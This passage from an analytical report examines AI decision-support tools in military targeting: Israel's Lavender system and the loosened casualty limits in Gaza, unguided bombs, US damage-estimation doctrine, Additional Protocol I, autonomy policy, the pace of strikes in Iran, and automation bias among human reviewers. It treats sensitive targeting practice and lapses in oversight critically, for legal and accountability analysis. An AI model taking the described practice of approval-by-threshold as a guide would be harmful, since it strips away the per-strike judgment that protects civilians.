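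Two of the denials are harder to reconcile with the officers' testimony, including the denial that any system tries to predict who is a terrorist. In 2023 the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, gave a private lecture about a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and he stressed that people made the final decisions. +972 obtained footage and slides from the lecture, which seems to be stronger evidence than anonymous testimony because an officer was describing his own unit's work before the dispute began. He didn't use the name Lavender, so the military could still be right about the database of that name.

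The military had earlier been more open about automation. In November 2023 it acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military also claimed the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

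The other difficult denial is that officers did not approve strikes by category. On this point there is now much better evidence.

### The order of 7 October

Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024), a New York Times investigation with many more sources than +972's. Over 25 of the interviewees had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. The reporters also reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers familiar with them.

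A New York Times investigation found that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, Israel's military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters, and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. Sometimes they could risk five civilian deaths, and only rarely ten or more. The new order also made warning shots on roofs optional, and officers said they rarely used them afterwards.

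This supports the higher of the two figures that Abraham's sources gave. Kingsley describes 20 as the risk that a mid-ranking officer could approve without asking anyone more senior, whereas one of Abraham's sources, A., describes it as a standing permission to kill that many people alongside any Hamas soldier. A. also says that in practice proportionality did not exist.

A casualty threshold determines who decides on a strike, but the law still requires someone to judge whether the civilian deaths would be excessive. Sarah Harrison, a former US Defense Department lawyer, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate in some cases and definitely not in others, so an army can't set one acceptable number for a whole category of targets. The Israeli order was lawful only if officers still made that judgment for each strike. The military says they did, but A. says they didn't,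 at least when the targets were junior men.

The New York Times team also found that units differed in how they confirmed that a man was a militant. Some officers did so only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units it was enough for his name to be in Lavender. The military denied that this was policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. This variation could explain why the accounts differ so much, since officers from careful and careless units could both be telling the truth.

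Kingsley's evidence on the occupancy estimate is especially strong, with seventeen soldiers and officials describing the model. The army estimated how many residents had left by dividing Gaza into 620 sectors, most a few city blocks in size, and comparing phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. Starting in November 2023, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the results were dangerously inaccurate.

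Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that in May 2024 researchers found operational data that the military had posted online, apparently by mistake, in the source code of its evacuation website. The data appeared to relate to systems for monitoring people's movements and projecting the civilian harm from attacks in particular areas. It doesn't prove how officers used the projections, but it is evidence that doesn't depend on anonymous testimony.

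The military told the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but that it had consistently acted within the law. It cited the scale of the Hamas attack, the fighters hiding among civilians and the tunnel network, and said such conditions affect which precautions are feasible. It did not answer questions about the occupancy model. It also said a panel was investigating hundreds of strikes. Nobody had been charged when the article appeared in December 2024.

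### Unguided bombs and the argument about accuracy

In December 2023, CNN reported a US intelligence assessment that about 40 to 45 percent of the 29,000 air-to-ground munitions Israel had used in Gaza, or about 11,600 to 13,050, were unguided. CNN's story, as carried by KTVZ, cited three people who had seen the assessment. A US official confirmed the figures in ABC News' *Amid outcry over civilian casualties in Gaza*. An Israeli spokesman said the military did not discuss the types of munition it used.

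A guided share of 55 to 60 percent is consistent with the military's later claim of a clear majority, and ABC News reported that it would be historically high for urban warfare. But the assessment doesn't break the figures down by target, so it can't confirm the rule that unguided bombs went to junior men at home, which still rests on the three officers' accounts.

The officers said the army did this to save expensive bombs. One, C., said these were in short supply and the army didn't want to waste them on unimportant people. Another, E., said commanders always feared a second war against Hezbollah in Lebanon. Kingsley gives a different reason for a slightly later period. Two officers told his team that by November 2023 the air force was running low on the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones, so pilots had to drop bombs without them.

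The two explanations are compatible, but if commanders were saving guided bombs, somebody had decided that keeping an expensive bomb mattered more than the added risk to the people near a junior militant. A decision to save bombs is the more likely explanation for the first weeks, because the shortage that Kingsley describes came later.

The defence of unguided bombs is that pilots can drop them accurately. Experts told ABC News that dive bombing and other tactics improve their accuracy. A pilot who dives towards the target can release the bomb closer to it, which leaves less time for wind and small aiming errors to push it off course. Bombs dropped this way do not simply land at random. Greater accuracy would also reduce the hazard area around the target, but how much depends on how low the pilots flew and how they released the bombs. Nobody has published those details for Gaza.

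In the strikes that Abraham's sources describe, however, accuracy made little difference to the civilians' safety because, as in the Mosul strike, they were inside the building that the pilot was trying to hit. Only a smaller bomb that destroyed a single floor, or an attack at another time or place, could have protected them.

The death of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, shows that guided bombs did not solve this problem. In 2014 Israel struck his home after two calls to neighbours and a warning shot on the roof, and everyone, including him, got out. On 10 October 2023 it attacked without warning while he was visiting his siblings. According to his brother, the strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family. The New York Times team used a fin that the family had found to identify the weapon as a guided one-ton bomb. As a senior commander, he would not have been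 covered by the rule about cheap bombs for junior men.

### How a long list and a high limit multiplied each other

None of the published accounts describes software recommending an unguided bomb for a junior militant. Israel had a program called Fire Factory for calculating munition loads, but neither +972 nor the New York Times mentions it in connection with these strikes. The table separates what the software reportedly produced from what people decided.

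| Step | Software output | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting a man | A score from 1 to 100 | Whose data to train on, the cut-off score, and whether to attack junior men at all |
| Confirming his identity | Flagged calls and phone locations | How much checking to require |
| Finding him | An alert that he was at home | Whom to track, and whether to attack him there |
| Choosing the bomb | None reported | Unguided bombs for junior men |
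| Estimating civilian deaths | A figure based on pre-war residents and phone use | Whether to rely on it without watching the house |
| Accepting civilian deaths | None reported | A limit for each rank |
| Choosing the hour | The time of the alert | When to attack, and whether to look again |

People made the decisions that most directly set the number of deaths per strike. With the same software but a limit of zero civilian deaths per strike on junior men, officers could have approved hardly any strikes on occupied homes. But a limit of 20 would have endangered far fewer families if it had applied to a few hundred carefully researched names instead of tens of thousands. The scale of the reported campaign required both the high limit and the long list of names.

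Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a force attacks every listed man's home where the estimated number of civilians is within a set limit. With a limit of five, 30 percent of the homes qualify, and they hold four civilians on average. Raising the limit to 20 increases the share of homes that qualify to 90 percent and the average to nine, so the total number of civilians in the attacked homes is almost seven times as high.

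| Names on the list | Limit per strike | Homes that pass | Average civilians per home | Civilians in the homes attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 20 | 90 | 9 | 810 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 900 | 9 | 8,100 |

A list ten times as long and a limit four times as high put 67 times as many civilians in danger. The increase is greater than 40 times (ten times four) because the higher limit allows strikes on more homes, and on homes with more people in them.

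A limit per strike also does not limit the total number of civilians endangered. According to Kingsley, the military set an overall limit on 8 October, under which strikes could endanger up to 500 civilians a day. That would have allowed 25 strikes a day at 20 civilians each. The leadership removed the limit two days later.

The officers said their superiors shouted at them for more targets. Lowering Lavender's cut-off immediately produced more names. Under the old method, an analyst would have needed hours to find each extra name, which limited how far anyone could relax the standard of proof in a day.

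Errors in the occupancy estimate further weakened the limit. In November 2023 Israel struck a house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. Dozens of relatives had moved in, and two surviving brothers counted 52 people in the house and at least 42 dead. If 80 percent of the neighbourhood had left (an invented figure, though Kingsley describes the area as largely depopulated), the model would have estimated 3.2 occupants, so lowering the limit to five would still have allowed the strike.

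A long list could in principle have reduced civilian deaths. Suppose the force in the example can make only 100 strikes, and 900 homes pass the limit of 20. If officers choose 100 of those homes at random, about 900 civilians will be in the homes they attack. If they choose 100 from the 300 homes with five civilians or fewer, the number falls to about 400.

Nothing in the officers' accounts suggests that anyone ranked homes this way. C. said that the only question was whether collateral damage allowed an attack on the building, and that when an attack fell through, he moved straight to the next target because another 36,000 were waiting. Rejecting a home therefore did not reduce the number of strikes, which depended on the supply of aircraft and bombs. The limit on collateral damage affected which families were in danger, but not how many.

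### What remains disputed

RUSI points out that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. The accounts also conflict on some points that matter for assigning responsibility.

Accounts differ on what Lavender does. Sixteen soldiers and officials told the New York Times that Israel had long kept databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of which was code-named Lavender. This seems closer to the military's description than to a program that scores the whole population. Both descriptions could be accurate if one tool does the scoring and another stores the results, but nobody has shown this publicly.

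It is also unclear how long the mass strikes on junior men lasted. E. said they took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. But +972 reports that the army approved Lavender for general use about two weeks into the war, which would leave almost no time for the campaign it describes. Another of Abraham's sources said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking programs a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. Kingsley's evidence also points to a longer period. On 5 November the military began to require special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat, an order that would have had little purpose if such strikes had already ended.

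The early dates weaken the claim that software caused the first wave of deaths. The order allowing 20 civilian deaths came within hours of the Hamas attack, and the air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days. On this timeline, the new rules came first and created a need for more names, which Lavender then helped supply.

The number of people who died in these strikes is unknown. The 37,000 names were potential targets, and no source reports how many of those men the army attacked. UN figures cited by +972 show that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month came from 1,340 families, an average of more than four per family. The monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 alone that each killed at least 15 people. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* repeats that figure from the New York Times report.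 These numbers are consistent with a campaign against occupied homes, but they don't show which strikes began with a name from Lavender or which bombs were unguided.

The Israeli military may not know how many civilians these strikes killed. In earlier wars, its intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this check for junior militants to save time, and 11 officers told the New York Times that the military rarely tried to count civilian deaths even when it reviewed a strike. Without those counts, officers could not tell whether their occupancy estimates were wrong, and they kept using them in later strikes.

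## What a commander must be told and must decide

In the Gaza strikes described above, the army set a limit on civilian deaths for each rank of target before anyone looked at a particular house. Under US doctrine, the person who approves a strike is supposed to make a new judgment each time, and the doctrine specifies some of what staff must tell that person first.

### Five questions before an attack

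The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce their damage-estimation method to five questions that someone must answer before attacking any target:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects, human shields or hazards such as toxic chemicals within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission?
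4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and do the rules of engagement require a higher commander to decide?

Staff should look for a less harmful method (question 3) before they estimate the casualties from the one they have (question 4). A program that outputs only one weapon and its casualty figure leaves out question 3.

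Question 5 combines two easily confused issues, whether a commander has the authority to approve a strike and whether the commander should approve it. Suppose a commander may approve strikes with up to five expected civilian casualties, and a strike on an almost worthless supply truck is expected to cause three. The commander has the authority to approve that strike but probably should not.

### What staff must disclose

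Staff must tell the commander about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind any technique they used to reduce harm, and about the quality of the supporting information. They can do this aloud or on the graphic that accompanies the estimate. If the analyst had to choose between measuring to the nearest building and measuring to the weakest one, staff should tell the commander which one the analyst chose and record the choice in the target's electronic folder. A chemical plant near the target needs a warning box on the graphic even if the planned weapon isn't expected to damage the plant.

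In the invented example of a post office beside a clinic, "low estimate, one guided bomb" would be accurate but too little for a commander to decide on. A useful briefing would add that the estimate is low only if the bomb bursts inside the building, that it assumes everyone at the clinic is indoors, that it makes no allowance for a guidance failure, and that the latest image is five weeks old. The commander could then ask for a new image or wait until the clinic closes.

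The disclosure rule dates from 2015 and concerns techniques such as delay fuzes and shielding. It doesn't expressly cover software that ranks weapons. A commander could therefore hear every required caveat about the fuze without learning that the software gave no weight to civilian harm. The current edition, which is classified, may cover such software.

The same instruction also prohibits using the method as the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target. In it, the Joint Chiefs note that the mission, the risk to friendly forces and strategic concerns can outweigh the estimate. The targeting doctrine also bans deciding by a casualty figure alone, so a commander can neither approve nor stop a strike solely because of the estimate.

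That seems right, but an officer in a hurry could misread the rule about delay. The rule restricts the use of an estimation method, and the Joint Chiefs state that the method does not change anyone's obligations under the law of war. If the harm would be excessive, the law forbids the attack, regardless of which worksheet was used to estimate it.

### Casualty thresholds and who decides

The United States formally called the casualty threshold the "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value". Adams (2017, Harvard National Security Journal) describes it as a per-strike limit on a decision-maker's authority.

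Peter Gersten, the general whom +972 cited on US limits on civilian casualties, ran a drone operations cell in 2001 and told Defense Daily how the limits arose. On 7 October 2001, a drone crew found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, getting into his car. A military lawyer objected that the four people around him might be civilians, the general held fire, and Omar escaped. US Central Command then set limits in advance so that a commander could answer such an objection at once. In his account, the limits began as a way to let strikes go ahead. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration.

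Even a limit of zero was not always met. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes an official finding that a coalition strike in Hatra, Iraq, had violated a threshold written as "NCV = 0".

The level of authority required could also change while the estimate stayed the same. In the campaign against Islamic State, only the head of Central Command could at first accept the risk of civilian casualties. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, the coalition later gave that power to the task-force commander or his deputy.

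Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 casualties. He said Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". The request may have been a formality, or Gersten may have brought only strong cases. To tell which, one would need to know how many strikes officers dropped because they didn't want to ask for approval.

A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that the department stopped using these thresholds in 2018 and removed them from doctrine because it found them neither effective nor useful. The classified edition of the damage-estimation instruction leaves them out.

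The practice of referring strikes to higher command may not have ended. The 2018 targeting doctrine still refers the most damaging strikes upward, and the Joint Targeting School still teaches the casualty worksheet. Commanders could also set a casualty threshold in their rules of engagement, but these are usually secret, so outsiders can't tell whether US orders for Iran contained one. A defense secretary can loosen such a threshold but can't change the legal duty behind it. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "stupid rules of engagement", and Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) responded that such rules must always accord with the laws of war.

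People who work on civilian harm disagree about the removal of numerical casualty thresholds. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that a threshold forces people to discuss what is acceptable before a campaign begins. Chris Woods of Airwars said there was strong evidence that lower thresholds produce better outcomes for civilians. Marc Garlasco of PAX saw little purpose in limiting a figure that nobody checks against actual deaths. David Deptula, a retired general, objected that a threshold of zero went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war, which gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

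Garlasco's objection applies most strongly to using the number to decide whether a strike is acceptable. Even a rough number has some value as a trigger for a second look. The main danger is that officers come to treat every strike below it as already approved.

### Sensitive targets

Some strikes need senior review for reasons other than the casualty figure. Under the 2015 instruction, a target was "sensitive" if the expected civilian harm, political consequences or other serious effects exceeded limits normally set in the rules of engagement. It then went through Sensitive Target Approval and Review. Every strike above the casualty threshold counted as sensitive, but a strike with a low estimate could also qualify, for example if its effects would cross an international border or it might release a toxic plume.

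Software that sorts strikes by expected casualties could rank a bomb dropped beside a fertiliser factory among the safer strikes, even if that strike needs a decision in Washington. The software must therefore keep a separate record of why a strike is sensitive.

### Articles 51 and 57

The most detailed treaty rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 protects civilians from attack and treats an attack as indiscriminate if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Article 57 lists the precautions that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must take. The table pairs the main duties with a question to ask when software has proposed the target, the weapon or the time.

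| Provision | Duty | Question about the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | What evidence did a person check besides the software's output? |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Take all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm | Did anyone look for a less harmful weapon or hour? |
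| 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from an attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm | Who weighed the harm against the advantage of this particular strike? |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive | Who is still watching, and can they stop it? |
| 57(3) | Among objectives offering a similar advantage, choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least | Did the ranking of targets take danger to civilians into account? |

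The second and third duties are separate. Suppose a large bomb on the post office would probably kill four civilians, and a reasonable commander would not call that excessive for a brigade headquarters. If a smaller bomb would do the same job and probably kill one, the attacker must still use the smaller one where feasible. A finding that a strike is proportionate therefore doesn't establish that the choice of weapon was lawful, and staying under a casualty threshold is even weaker evidence that it was.

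The Protocol binds the states that have joined it. The United States signed but never ratified it, and neither Israel nor Iran is a party. Customary law, which arises from general practice that states regard as legally binding, contains many of the same rules. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding on its forces, but does not accept every provision of the Protocol as worded. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, concludes that the duty to verify targets is probably customary in both wars between states and civil wars.

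Much depends on the word "feasible". In a related treaty on weapons, states defined feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an attacker who chooses a fast AI-enabled method can't then plead lack of time. This argument is persuasive for a long list of fixed buildings, where the attacker sets the pace, but weaker for a missile launcher that is about to fire, because the enemy has created the deadline. A commander who uses urgency as a justification should therefore be able to explain what caused it.

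### Must an attacker use guided munitions?

Neither article mentions guided munitions. The question is whether the duty to minimise harm requires them when a force has them.

The common view is that attackers have no general duty to use guided weapons. The *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), which a group of experts drafted at Harvard, takes this position but accepts that an attacker sometimes can't comply with the law without one. Supporters of this view add that feasibility includes the need to keep scarce weapons for later targets. They also worry that a fixed duty would hold wealthy states to a stricter rule than poor ones, or would favour a large guided bomb over a small unguided one that does less harm.

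Stuart Belt, by contrast, argued in the *Naval Law Review* in 2000, after the Kosovo war, that customary law had come to require precision munitions in urban areas. Such a rule has practical appeal because, if every force can plead future needs, the duty to minimise harm may never affect which munitions its aircraft carry.

US practice is weaker evidence for Belt's rule than it looks. The 2015 instruction strongly discourages unguided bombs near civilians, but the Joint Chiefs say the method should not be read as state practice under customary law. They presumably wanted to adopt cautious policies without creating a legal obligation.

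The middle position in the 2009 manual seems the most defensible. Under it, an attacker needs a specific reason to use an unguided bomb when the aircraft also carries a guided one that would work equally well and cut the expected harm from four to one. Saving the guided bomb for later is a specific reason only if staff can say what it may be needed for. Price alone is a poor reason when lives are at stake, although a force with a limited budget will reply that spending more here leaves less for protection elsewhere. The reported policy in Gaza of saving guided bombs by using unguided ones on junior militants would be hard to defend unless officers weighed the need to save them against the danger to each household.

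Planning software could make disputes over weapon choice easier to resolve. If it stores the options it compared, investigators can see whether a less harmful weapon was available at the time. A force that records only the chosen option loses evidence that might have justified the choice.

### Why proportionality is more than a number

Many scholars of the law of war argue that no formula can determine whether harm is excessive. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage of destroying the post office depends on what the brigade is doing that day. The harm also includes injuries and damage to civilian property, which a death count leaves out. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, commanders have a fairly broad margin of judgment and are expected to use common sense and act in good faith. The usual legal test is what a reasonable commander would have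 concluded from the information available at the time.

A single casualty estimate can hide differences that matter to a commander. In one hypothetical strike, four civilians will almost certainly die. In another, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody will die and a 10 percent chance that the bomb will hit an occupied shelter and kill 40 people. Both strikes have an expected death toll of four, so both fall below a threshold of five. In the second case, though, an hour of observation might show whether the shelter is occupied.

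Some people who don't want more strikes also defend numerical estimates of civilian harm. Without an estimate, a commander can call almost any harm acceptable, and reviewers have nothing to compare with similar cases. Written estimates also let reviewers discover that a headquarters always underestimates harm. Most critics accept estimating how many people would be harmed but object to treating that number as the decision.

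Software makes this dispute more pressing, because whoever set the weight on civilian harm may never have seen the targets. A score can help sort options, but it can't replace the commander's judgment. If the weight is hidden, the commander may not realise that the program has already compared harm with advantage.

### What the rules say about machine advice

The law of war has no special rule for software that gives advice. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (CNN, 2026) that the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the targeting process AI can be used. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told him that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including the output of any AI system.

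It is hard to call a commander's reliance on an AI tool reasonable if nobody knows how the tool performs in the conditions at hand. Human Rights Watch argues that the duties in Article 57 assume an attacker can foresee its performance. The organization wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put safeguards in place. Israel responds, as it did about Lavender, that a person still verifies each target.

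Wolf shows why a final check by one person may not be enough. He divides the process into stages: deciding which group of people is a lawful target, choosing a method of classification, choosing the features that mark someone as a member, applying them, and then identifying and locating the individual. An error in choosing features, such as using one that civil defence workers share with militants, affects thousands of names before an officer sees any of them. Wolf argues that precautions must apply at every stage. He still considers human oversight essential, but finds that precautions outside the operator's role are possible and sometimes necessary.

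His article covers target verification, but the same reasoning applies to weapons and timing. The staff who set the weight the program gives to civilian harm, or who let it move a strike to another hour, are arguably among "those who plan" the attack. Confirming that the post office houses a headquarters does not check either of those decisions.

Software may also raise the legal standard. A hurried staff could once fairly say that it had no time to compare twenty combinations of bomb, fuze and hour. If a program can compare them in seconds, the comparison becomes feasible, and a force that uses the speed only to strike more targets will find it harder to claim that it took every practicable precaution.

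### US policy and NATO doctrine

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected.

The second category includes weapons that alert operators to potential targets, rank selected targets or time the shot, so the directive covers a missile system that does any of these. It largely excludes planning software that sends recommendations to many different units and releases no weapons itself. The boundary is unclear when the software feeds directly into a weapon's controls. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees the lack of agreement on what counts as an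 autonomous weapon as a critical gap.

The directive may soon change, if it hasn't already. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported the president's order on 8 June. According to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, a presidential memorandum from early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended in early September 2026, so it is worth checking whether a new text has replaced the 2023 one before relying on it.

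Officials say people remain in charge. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told senators in 2026. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. But the directive calls only for "appropriate" judgment and doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of the Joint Chiefs' targeting doctrine that was approved in April 2026 but not released to the public. A new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require complete autonomy. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine doesn't supply. Mail.ru's Russian summary, *Bloomberg*, adds that the doctrine warns against relying too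 heavily on AI output without human control. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own.

These statements are compatible if the chapter describes a possible future and the officials describe the present. But when we are assured that a human decides, we learn little about what that human knows. The next section covers how reviewers behave after a machine has given an answer.

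Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a hypothetical targeting program through the planning phase of the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway and compared it with ordinary flight-planning software. They found plenty of general guidance on responsible AI, but no mandatory oversight plan and no specific review at which a program office must show that users can supervise and override the system. A tool could therefore reach a headquarters without documented limits on its use.

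The study also found no clear requirement to record which data, model version and settings produced each release. Without that record, a commander can't tell whether today's recommendation comes from the version that passed its tests. The study is limited because one analyst did all the coding. Program offices may also add the missing safeguards themselves, so the gap in the rules doesn't show that any fielded system has failed.

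Fewer specialists are now available to help commanders. The Department of War (the administration's current name for the Defense Department) reports in its *DoW 2025 CP CoE Annual Report* (2026) that the staff of its civilian-protection centre fell from about 40 to 9 during 2025, and that related posts at the combatant commands were also cut.

NATO uses a similar six-phase targeting cycle. Its 2021 AI strategy calls for human responsibility, traceability and the ability to disengage a system that behaves unexpectedly, but these principles don't specify what a strike file must contain. Every NATO member except the United States and Türkiye has joined Additional Protocol I, so an allied officer who helps plan an American-led strike may have treaty duties that the American commander does not. If a shared program leaves out information the officer needs to meet those duties, the officer can't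 lawfully take its recommendation on trust.

### What the approval file should contain

The list below is an unofficial one for strikes where software proposed the weapon or the time. It draws on the US disclosure rules, the duties in Article 57 and the gaps described above. In a hurried strike, staff can cover the same points aloud while someone keeps a log. The Joint Chiefs want staff to document even verbal field estimates and to have a certified analyst in the approval chain.

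- **The attack:** target, aimpoint, weapon, number, fuze and permitted hours in clock time.
- **Identification:** the evidence that the target is military, when each item was collected, and which items a person checked without relying on the software.
- **The software:** its name and version, the age of its data, what its score rewards, and the weight or limit it puts on civilian harm. Note any setting that staff changed for this operation.
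- **The alternatives:** the least harmful combination of weapon and hour that would still achieve the aim, its expected casualties, and the reason for rejecting it.
- **The estimate:** its level and result, the people expected inside the target and nearby, the worst plausible outcome, and the assumptions that would change the answer if they were wrong.
- **What the estimate omits:** guidance failure, passers-by and secondary explosions, with a note on any that are likely here.
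- **The advantage:** what this strike should achieve today, in plain words. A priority score is not enough.
- **Urgency:** what the force would lose by waiting, and whether the deadline comes from the enemy or from its own schedule.
- **Authority:** who may approve the strike, any threshold that applies, and any other reason to treat the target as sensitive.
- **Legal advice and dissent:** the lawyer's view of this weapon at this hour, whether software drafted any of it, and any unresolved objection from an analyst.
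- **Stopping the attack:** the facts that would cancel it, the person watching for them, their line to the crew, and the time at which approval expires.
- **The decision:** the commander's reasons in two or three sentences of his or her own, with the times at which the file arrived and the commander signed it.

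## Why human approval can miss a bad recommendation

An approval file like the one in the previous section is useful only if the people who check it have time to read it and can recognise a bad plan.

### The pace of strikes in Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). That is one target every 86 seconds. The number of people who reviewed the targets doesn't seem to be public. If twenty people had worked the full day without a break, each target would have had just under 29 minutes of one person's time, or about 14 minutes if they had each worked a 12-hour shift. The approval file has twelve entries, so even 29 minutes allows less than two and a half minutes for each.

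One target can also involve many decisions about weapons. General Dan Caine said that US forces had delivered tens of thousands of pieces of ordnance in two days, according to the Department of War's briefing transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. They struck more than 1,250 targets in the first 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. Even 20,000 pieces would average about 16 per target. The number of bombs per target could be much lower, because Caine may have included cannon rounds or defensive missiles, but a reviewer who approves one target may still be approving several aimpoints and fuzes.

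The biggest caveat is that staff had prepared many of these targets long before the attack. Caine described the attack as the result of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning, and said missiles and other long-range weapons had hit hundreds of pre-planned targets. Suppose staff had already reviewed 900 of the first 1,000 targets properly and needed five minutes per target to confirm that nothing had changed. Those checks would take 75 of the 480 hours that twenty reviewers have in a day, leaving about four hours for each of the other 100 targets. On those assumptions, the review could have been thorough.

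The first day was also unusual. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The opening pace was not a record either, as Airwars notes that Israel claimed 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours of its September 2024 campaign in Lebanon.

Advance preparation helps more with identifying a building than with deciding when to strike it. Caine said the attack took place in daylight and depended on a "trigger event" carried out by Israeli forces. The president gave the final order less than ten hours before the attack began. A review finished months earlier could not have covered the hour of the attack unless staff had prepared casualty estimates for several possible hours. Files on buildings also go out of date. An Israeli analyst told The Economist (*Intelligence software led to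 military targeting machines*) that when strikes in Gaza killed civilians, it was often because Hamas had left the building and families had moved in.

The claim by Palantir's Shyam Sankar, which Democracy Now! replayed, implies even less time per target. If one person did the planning work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks, working 12 hours every day, each target got about five minutes of planning. Much of that work may have been updating old files, and other people may have spent much longer on approval. But at five minutes each, the planner can't have looked closely at many of the plans, so any careful check had to come from somebody else.

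Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, said humans would always decide what to shoot and when. The Economist reports that people in both the American and Israeli forces approve each target except in extreme circumstances, such as defence against a large missile attack. Neither account gives the time people spend on each approval, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* finds that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

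### How people respond to machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should have led people to reject it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* measured both tendencies in cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with the general public.

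In May 2025 the researchers emailed 529 cadets, of whom 236 completed the survey in return for a few bonus points. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from a larger survey that two of the researchers had run in nine countries in 2022.

Each person had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more, each with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. They first gave their own answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

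To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier AI rounds, in which people could check the advice against what they saw. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. These adjusted rates are more relevant to human review because they estimate how often people accept a bad recommendation.

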